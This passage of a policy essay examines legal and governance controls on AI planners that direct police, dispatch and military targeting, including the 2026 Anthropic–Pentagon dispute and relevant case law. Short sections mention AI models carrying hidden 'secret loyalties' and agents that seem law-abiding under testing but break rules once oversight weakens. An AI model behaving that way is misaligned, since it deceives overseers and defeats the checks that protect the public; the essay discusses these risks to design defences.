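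But people also commit terrible abuses. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some fleeing villagers and reported the killing, but few of the soldiers on the ground tried to stop it. Police officers also abuse their discretion in smaller ways, such as stopping some drivers more often than others or looking up a former partner's address. A planner that follows a published rule could prevent some of these abuses.

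The number of people who see an unlawful order still affects the chance that someone will refuse or report it. Probasco gave staffing figures of 20 for the Maven targeting cell and 2,000 for its 2003 predecessor. If each person who sees the order has a 1 in 200 chance of refusing or reporting it, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 20 people will do so, and it is almost certain that at least one of 2,000 will.

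The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but most follow their colleagues, and many of the 2,000 would never have seen the order. A leader can also hand-pick 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000, so the small team is a weaker check than calculated.

Present systems still depend on many people. Maven relies on analysts to check its labels and on commanders to approve strikes, and drones need pilots, mechanics and people to charge their batteries. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stage a coup with today's planners. But a mechanic who charges a drone can't tell whom it follows, and an engineer who connects a camera feed may never learn what the planner does with it. A public body should therefore count how many people would recognise misuse and could stop it.

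Defenders of automation can also reply that a machine's decisions are easier to inspect than an officer's motives. An auditor can compare today's formula with last month's, or rerun an old case to see if the answer has changed. This is an advantage only if the auditor is independent. The logs mainly help the police chief if the chief controls them, the planner and the auditor's job.

### Six points of control

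To misuse a planner, someone has to control its objective, escalation threshold, data, software updates, access rights or off switch. The table is a rough guide to who usually controls each one, but every agency should check its own arrangements.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | How misuse could show |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Senior officials on paper, though the vendor's engineers often write the formula | Drones gather where the published priorities give no reason to send them, such as outside a newspaper office |
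| Escalation threshold | An operations manager or the vendor | Fewer cases reach people, although the planner makes as many decisions as before |
| Data | The agencies that own the feeds and watch lists | A name or address appears on a list without a case number |
| Software updates | The vendor | Old test cases get different answers after a supposedly minor update |
| Access rights | The agency's system administrators | Searches match no open case, or off-duty staff log in |
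| Off switch | The duty supervisor, and sometimes the vendor | Cameras go dark just before an incident, or the switch does nothing in a drill |

The escalation threshold may be the easiest setting to misuse without anyone noticing. In the port example, a staff shortage was enough to let many more decisions go ahead without human review. A manager who wanted less scrutiny could make the same change on purpose and blame staffing.

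Software updates are harder for outsiders to check. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve a particular person or group. An agency's ordinary test cases would probably miss a loyalty that affects the planner's behaviour only in a political crisis.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, publicly disputed who should set the limits on a military AI system. Anthropic had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Claude also powered the language features in Maven, according to CSIS. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

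According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

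On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions, which implied that the country couldn't do without it.

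Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to an agreement. The department's offices then received 180 days to remove Claude.

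### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the law before her, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else but not to punish Anthropic in this way.

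In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September, the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority read the second law more broadly, as covering the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with a noble motive. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

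The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

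### What Anthropic could actually control

In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither, which the government did not rebut. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before approving it. In the next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about operations and discussed only the risk from updates.

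The appeals court's majority relied on that risk too. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the majority wrote. This is a fair point about any supplier. The Pentagon could decline an update, but its software would become outdated if it kept doing so, so a supplier has some influence even without an off switch. Testing updates can limit that influence, but only if the testers can find a change that someone wanted to hide.

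Replacing Anthropic doesn't remove the problem. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic's two bans were also weaker than they seemed in the public argument. They existed only in a contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone with access reported it.

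### Should a supplier limit a lawful government?

The case for the Pentagon is partly democratic, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. A supplier with the power to refuse for good reasons could also use it for bad ones, such as pleasing a large customer abroad. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that a military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over the lawful uses of a critical system.

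That worry is partly about delay, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael said that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

However, "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful, sometimes in secret, and a court may take years to rule otherwise. Developers may also know about failures that a general hasn't seen. A company is normally free to turn down a contract, but Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat as well.

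Limits that a supplier states openly before signing a contract are much easier to justify than a power to interfere during an operation. The government can read them and choose another supplier, as Amodei offered to help it do. This justification is weaker if nobody else sells a comparable system, because the supplier's terms then constrain the government as a law would, without a legislature having passed them.

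A supplier's refusal is a weak check on misuse because the buyer can turn to other suppliers. According to CSIS, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's refusal did make the Pentagon's demand public, and publicity is also one of the most useful effects a soldier's refusal can have.

### Depending on one vendor

The dispute was so disruptive partly because the Pentagon had no replacement ready. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael said, explaining that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. He promised that the department would never again rely on a single model.

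Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Their aim is to prevent a coup, because a secret loyalty in one company's model would then affect only part of the government. But using several vendors also makes it easier to ignore one that objects. If three companies can run a city's drones, the police chief can give a questionable job to the company least likely to object.

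An agency that uses several models may still depend on one company. Palantir says its software works with many AI models, but Palantir has been Project Maven's main industry partner since shortly after Google withdrew in 2018. Changing the language model inside Maven would leave Palantir's platform in place. A city could likewise replace the model that drafts its dispatch plans and still be unable to leave the company that stores its maps, user accounts and call history. The city's contract should let it export all of these in a usable form, and the city should occasionally try running a second vendor's software on past cases.

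### Safeguards inside government

A simple way to protect the objective and the escalation threshold is to require two separate offices to approve any change to either. For example, a police chief could propose a change and the city's auditor could approve or reject it. The main difficulty is keeping the second office independent. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence before it designated Anthropic under the first law. Michael wrote the assessment instead, although he was also negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such work in a reorganisation, but the California court held that this broke the rules.

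Two offices that answer to the same person may not decide independently. Requiring both to agree can also cause delays in an emergency. An agency could let one office make an urgent change that lapses after 24 hours unless the other confirms it, provided that nobody can keep the change in force by renewing it every day.

Reporting to a legislature involves people who don't work for the planner's controller, but the reports may contain very little information. The law in the California case required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his six identical letters didn't discuss any. A planner's reports should therefore include specific figures, such as how often officials changed the threshold and how many people drones followed without human approval. Even a detailed report does little if the legislature's majority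 supports whoever is misusing the system.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether to renew a power. The US government used section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times before Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. When the section came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date was useful once legislators and the public knew how the government was using the section, but until then renewal was close to routine.

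Dependence on the planner can also make renewal of its authority automatic. An expiry date limits that authority only if the fallback works. If a fire service has dismissed its dispatchers, its council can't safely let the authority expire, whatever it thinks of the planner.

Dividing control of sensing and force would let one office direct cameras and drones, and another send armed officers or weapons. Someone who took over one office could then watch people or use force, but would need the other office's help to do both well. But this division gives up some of the benefits of joint planning. In the port example, the expected loss is a quarter higher under the best separate plans than under the joint plan. The two offices can avoid this by following a shared plan, though whoever writes that plan then has influence over both.

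The offices should have the same information and separate only their powers to act. Dividing the information would be more dangerous, as the Patriot crew's narrow view of the airspace showed.

### Building a planner that refuses

If machines replace people who might have refused an unlawful order, engineers could try to build machines that refuse it too. At My Lai, a machine that reliably refused to fire on unarmed people would have behaved far better than most of the soldiers did. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government gives agents any of its power, it should verify that they will obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to.

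The proposal is still at the research stage. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars to work on the proposal's open questions.

The main objection is that nobody can yet be sure such an agent would keep obeying the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent might appear to follow the law during tests, then break it once oversight weakens. People can do this too, but a thousand officers are unlikely to all do it at once, whereas a thousand drones running the same model might.

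Even an obedient planner may not detect an unlawful order. Each two-minute drone flight past a journalist's house could be legal on its own, while a month of them amounts to surveillance that needs a warrant. An official can also give the planner false information, for example by listing the journalist as a missing person. If engineers make the planner stricter to prevent this, it may refuse to search for someone who really is missing.

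A law-following planner would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon either. The Pentagon asked for all lawful uses, and a planner that refused only unlawful orders would have allowed them. Amodei was concerned that the law on surveillance had fallen behind, which is a problem for legislators to fix.

Finally, whoever controls the software updates can remove the planner's refusals. An agency that wants to rely on these refusals should require two offices to approve any change to them, and should regularly give the planner a realistic unlawful order in a simulator to check that it still refuses.

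## Checking the legal authority to delegate decisions

A planner that refuses unlawful orders needs a list of what is unlawful, and officials need much the same list before they switch any planner on. Lawyers can build it by asking five questions in order:

1. Does the public body hold the power at all?
2. May it pass that power to someone else?
3. May a machine exercise it?
4. What must a person do before the decision takes effect?
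5. What must the body tell the people it affects?

If the answer to an early question is no, the later ones usually don't matter. For example, a fire service that has no power to film people's bedrooms can't gain that power by carefully reviewing each flight.

The powers of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command are still undecided. Its organisers plan to confer with Congress by 31 December 2026 on what they should be, including "service-like authorities", Vincent reported.

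The answers also depend on what the planner does. The table is a rough guide to three acts, and details differ between countries.

| Question | Moving a camera | Sending an officer to stop someone | Proposing a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the body hold the power? | Usually, in public places | Police do, if there are grounds for the stop | Armed forces do, within the law of war |
| May it pass the power on? | Usually, to trained staff | Dispatch, yes; the officer must still justify the stop | Commanders can authorise others to approve strikes |
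| May a machine exercise it? | Often, for short routine looks | It may send the officer, but its alert alone may not justify a stop | It may propose, but people remain responsible for the attack |
| What must a person do? | Authorise long or covert surveillance | Judge whether the grounds are good enough | Verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians |
| What must the body tell people? | Its policy on cameras | In Britain, the grounds for any search | A warning to civilians, if circumstances permit |

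### Can software hold a delegated power?

During the Second World War, a British official requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona, a food company. The company objected that the ministers who legally held the power had never considered the matter. In 1943 the Court of Appeal ruled that an official's decision is legally the minister's own, because no minister could personally take every decision that Parliament assigns to the office, and the minister still answers to Parliament for the result.

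The Carltona principle covers civil servants within a department. Other bodies usually need a power in legislation to delegate. Under the Local Government Act 1972, for example, an English council can delegate most of its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, but the Act does not list software as an option.

Some powers are too serious to delegate even within a department. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally, and a more junior minister had done it.

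Whether the principle extends to software is unsettled. A minister can question, retrain or dismiss an official who decides badly, which is part of what makes the minister's responsibility real. If planning software made the decision, the minister would have to question whoever configured it.

Parliament has sometimes expressly authorised automated decisions. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for operating it. This could imply that other bodies need similar wording before a machine can decide for them, but Parliament may only have been removing doubt about whether the law already allowed it.

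In *Pintarich* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter that seemed to excuse a taxpayer from some interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to adapt to technology. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but it shows how an agency could disown its software's output.

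A public body without express wording that lets it delegate decisions is probably safest if a named officer adopts the criteria and remains the legal decision-maker, while the planner applies them. Even then, British courts don't let a public body follow a policy so rigidly that it refuses to listen to anyone with something new to say. An escalation threshold could break this rule if cases above it never reach a person. A caller ranked last by the planner needs some way to tell a dispatcher that the ranking is wrong.

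### Europe's high-risk rules and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists uses of AI it treats as high-risk. One entry covers software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical crews, or sets priorities for dispatching them. A planner that chooses which fire engine goes to the warehouse fits this entry almost exactly. The law enforcement entries include software that assesses the reliability of evidence, estimates the risk that someone will offend, or profiles people during an investigation.

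A planner that only turns cameras may fall outside both groups. A drone that flies to an emergency ahead of the crew is a less clear case, because it might count as part of the emergency response.

The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a human decision, but not if they materially influence the outcome or profile people. A vendor might also claim this exemption for its planner, but the claim would be hard to support if dispatchers nearly always accept the planner's proposals.

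Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The organization using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this. These duties are a reasonable start, but they don't guarantee that oversight works in practice.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. For the warehouse planner, the people affected include residents of the district that loses its cover when the engine leaves.

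Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the digital omnibus, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment entered into force only six days before the original date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the postponement on delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

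A city that signs a five-year contract in December 2026 will spend four of those years under the new rules, so it should write them into the contract. The 2024 text gave older systems used by public authorities until August 2030 to comply, so it is worth checking which date applies to each planner.

The omnibus made three other changes that matter to a control room:

- Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, which is a weaker duty.
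- More organisations, including those that use high-risk systems, may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. A police force could use this to check whether false alerts fall more heavily on one group.
- Legislators narrowed the meaning of a "safety component" to exclude software intended only for purposes such as service efficiency. This shouldn't remove dispatch planners from the high-risk list, because the dispatch entry doesn't depend on that term.

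The Act does not cover AI that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends its drone planner to the police for a flood response, the Act can apply to that use because the planner no longer serves only those purposes. The Act can also apply when a port shares one planner between its own guards and the navy.

### When a score counts as a decision

Older European rules already apply to some planners. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are consent, contracts and legislation with suitable safeguards. A separate Law Enforcement Directive covers police work against crime. It prohibits solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position or significantly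 affect them, unless legislation allows such decisions and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

An ambulance service makes a significant decision about a person when it lets software choose which patient waits. Moving a drone from one warehouse roof to another usually doesn't count as such a decision, because it affects no particular person.

Putting a person at the end of the process may not avoid these rules. In the SCHUFA case, a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be unprotected, because the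 lender often couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

The same reasoning could cover a planner that ranks callers for a dispatcher who almost never changes the order. The case concerned a private contract under the GDPR and didn't decide the question for policing, but the similar wording of the police directive makes the argument for extending it fairly strong. The judges didn't specify how often someone must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it. An agency that wants to rely on its dispatchers' independence should therefore keep evidence of when and why they depart from the ranking.

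Affected people can also ask how the software reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled that a company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A public body can avoid many of these problems by not buying a planner whose ranking it can't explain.

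The United Kingdom, by contrast, has replaced its general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission to make most of them, under rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so the law restricts a system that dispatches ambulances more than one that sends crews to burst water mains.

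A decision is solely automated under the 2025 Act if no person has "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This review could come too late for someone officers have already stopped.

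### Moving a camera

The thermal camera in the warehouse example would cause little legal trouble in the United States while it points at the warehouse. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police conducted a search, which normally requires a warrant, when they aimed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. A planner that turns the camera towards neighbouring houses may therefore need legal authority that it didn't need for the warehouse.

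The duration of surveillance also matters. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days of a phone's location records from a network operator. Lower courts then had to decide how far the ruling applied to cameras.

In 2020, Baltimore's police tested aircraft that photographed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a building and combine the track with footage from ground cameras. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 that looking up people's movements in these records without a warrant was unconstitutional. The dissenters saw the program as short-term tracking of people in public.

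A network of police drones could build up a similar record by accident. Even short flights would be enough if the planner kept every video and let officers search them all by place and time. A short retention period would reduce the problem, as would requiring officers to get a warrant before piecing together one person's movements.

The Supreme Court ruled on tracking again on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google eventually gave them Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his location data. The court held, six to three, that obtaining the data was a search, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

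The government argued that two hours was much less intrusive than the longer period in *Carpenter*. The majority replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, applies only when police go "too far". The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

Defence lawyers will probably use this reasoning against drones, but courts won't necessarily apply it to them. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, including inside buildings, whereas a drone over a street captures what passers-by could see. Appeals courts have also been more tolerant of fixed cameras. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit allowed about 18 months of recording from cameras on utility poles, and in 2022 the First Circuit split evenly over eight months of it. Both rulings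 came before *Chatrie*, so other courts may reconsider the question.

Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Chatrie* may matter more to anyone designing a planner. NC Criminal Law reports that she objected to Google and the police narrowing the list of phones in several steps without a judge's supervision. A planner that started with everyone near a robbery and worked down to one suspect would face the same objection.

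British law depends more on how the police use a camera than on the camera itself. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covert surveillance for a specific investigation needs authorisation if it is likely to reveal private information. For the police, a superintendent normally gives this authorisation, and an AI planner does not hold that rank. An immediate response to events needs no such authorisation, so a drone can fly to an emergency call without it. It is much harder to apply this exception to thirty short observations of the same person over a month.

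Police also need rules for overt cameras. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A planner that makes both choices would need published criteria at least as clear as those required for officers.

In the EU, adding face matching to a camera changes its legal position. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from identifying people by their faces in public in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. For those purposes, officers usually need approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use.

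### Sending an officer to stop someone

A planner can usually send an officer to a street corner without needing legal grounds, because an officer may go there and look around. The law becomes stricter when the officer stops someone.

American police officers may briefly stop someone only if they have reasonable suspicion based on specific facts they can explain. Courts have so far treated a machine alert rather like an anonymous tip. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), ShotSpotter reported gunfire in Peoria, Illinois, and an officer stopped the only car leaving the area. The Seventh Circuit upheld the stop two to one, but relied on the whole situation, including 911 calls, the officer's fast arrival and the nearly empty streets. The majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough.

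Denise Green's case shows what can happen when everyone assumes somebody else has checked. In San Francisco in 2009, an automatic number-plate reader misread one digit of the plate on Green's burgundy Lexus and matched it to a stolen grey truck. The photograph was too blurred to read, but the officers operating the camera radioed the match to others. A sergeant then stopped Green at gunpoint without comparing her plate with the alert. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

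Having one planner control both the sensors and the dispatch would remove the confusion between the two groups of officers, but it would also remove one of the two chances to notice the wrong plate.

American and British courts differ over who has to know the grounds for a police action. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may act on another department's bulletin if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. If the bulletin comes from a planner, it is unclear whose suspicion counts. In the UK, the House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that the grounds for an arrest must be in the arresting officer's own mind. The officer can rely on a briefing, but a bare instruction to arrest somebody is not enough.

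The British rule gives a good design standard for any planner. A dispatch message should tell the officer what the sensor detected, when, how often such alerts are right, and whether anyone has expressed doubt. The officers at Kenwood High School received a description that left out nearly all of this.

Alerts can also affect police suspicion in ways nobody planned. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) criticises the "substitution myth", the belief that automation takes over a task and leaves everything around it unchanged. The main example is a 2021 report by Chicago's inspector general, which found that some officers cited how often ShotSpotter alerts occurred in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone there. Police had found evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of alerts.

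Microphones also raise the number of recorded shots, so police can more easily stop people in districts that have them, just because of where the equipment is. A department could prevent this by telling officers that an alert counts only toward stopping people with some connection to that alert.

### Proposing a strike

In war, the main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong.

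Most governments take this to mean that the duties fall on people, whatever software they use. An AI planner may find a lorry and suggest a missile, but a commander has to decide whether the lorry is a lawful target and whether the attack would do excessive harm to people nearby. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol but accepts that it is bound by similar duties.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A commander with one old photograph may have no way to check it, but one whose planner can send a drone in four minutes probably does. Better sensing can therefore increase the amount of checking the law requires. It also makes speed a weaker excuse for not checking. A crew facing an incoming missile has no time to spare, but a headquarters attacking a building that has stood for years could usually wait for a newer picture.

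Article 36 of the Protocol requires a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". "Means" and "method" are arguably wide enough to include targeting software. A country that accepts this reading would have to decide which software updates are big enough to need a fresh review.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

American policy has its own review, under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is weaker than requiring a person to approve each shot. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

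The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires people who authorise, direct or operate weapons with autonomous functions to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Operators need clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. These are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and either the under secretary for research (before development) or the under secretary for acquisition (before fielding) (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* is about notifying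 Congress of such waivers.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring it to review the text every year. It also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should confirm that it is still in force.

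AI has changed enormously since January 2023, which is a good reason to revise the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy frequently. But in a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how a quick rewrite would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his argument that a host country might close its bases to US forces if an American weapon killed its civilians. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily tested system into killing them.

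A directive is also easier to change than a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the existing review into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop these systems, and ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters see the limits as compatible with rapid adoption. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

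### A planner that chooses targets but fires nothing

The directive applies to weapon systems. A planner such as the one inside Maven has no warhead, and an operator approves its proposals, so it can strongly influence who dies without the senior review that a single autonomous drone might need.

Suppose a planner selects a lorry and sends its coordinates to an armed drone, which flies there and fires. If lawyers examine the two separately, neither is an autonomous weapon system, because the planner can't engage targets and the drone can't select them. Together they meet the definition because they do both.

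CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should expressly include software that commands weapons, because the definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The Pentagon's dictionary supports treating the planner and the drone as one system, since it defines a weapon system as weapons plus all the related equipment they need. On that reading, the two already need review, though the Pentagon could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification.

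But CSIS goes further and would include any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, this could include a program that orders fuel for bombers. If three senior officials had to approve every such program, they would soon be approving them without reviewing them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over rewriting them completely.

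Even CSIS's definition would leave out planning software whose proposals a person approves in a few seconds. This may be the more important gap, because armed forces mostly use such software this way today. The law of war still binds the person who approves the strike, but no senior official has to examine the software first. Gallego also asked about this type of system in the letter, including targeting recommendations from decision-support AI.

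A narrower rule could close most of the gap. Software that proposes particular people or places to attack would need realistic testing and a legal review, and would be re-examined after major updates. The senior officials would review it only if a strike could go ahead without a person's approval. Fuel-ordering software would be exempt from both requirements. Changing the settings to move authority from the officer to the planner would trigger the senior officials' review.

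### Talks on international limits

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. Even if the group agreed on every element, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify the agreement itself.

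More than 150 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025, but the United States and Russia, two of the countries that matter most, voted against it.

The experts' 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition would help cover the planner and the drone, because it treats them as one system. It would not cover a planner whose proposals a person accepts, however quickly the person does so.

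On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact is only a proposal and creates no duties. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. British police forces and fire services that buy planners in the next year will therefore have to rely mostly on existing laws.

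## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

None of these laws will be much help to a person harmed by planning software unless someone can establish what happened. An investigator can ask a human dispatcher why an officer went to a particular street, but when software made the decision, the answer depends mostly on which records the public body had decided to keep.

### A wrongful stop at the port

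Suppose that on one of the invented port's busy nights, the drone's camera detects someone near the fence in Zone A carrying a long object. The planner sends the officer, who handcuffs the person, an electrician with a valid pass and a length of pipe. The table shows a complete record of this decision and, for each field, a question that nobody could answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
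|---|---|---|
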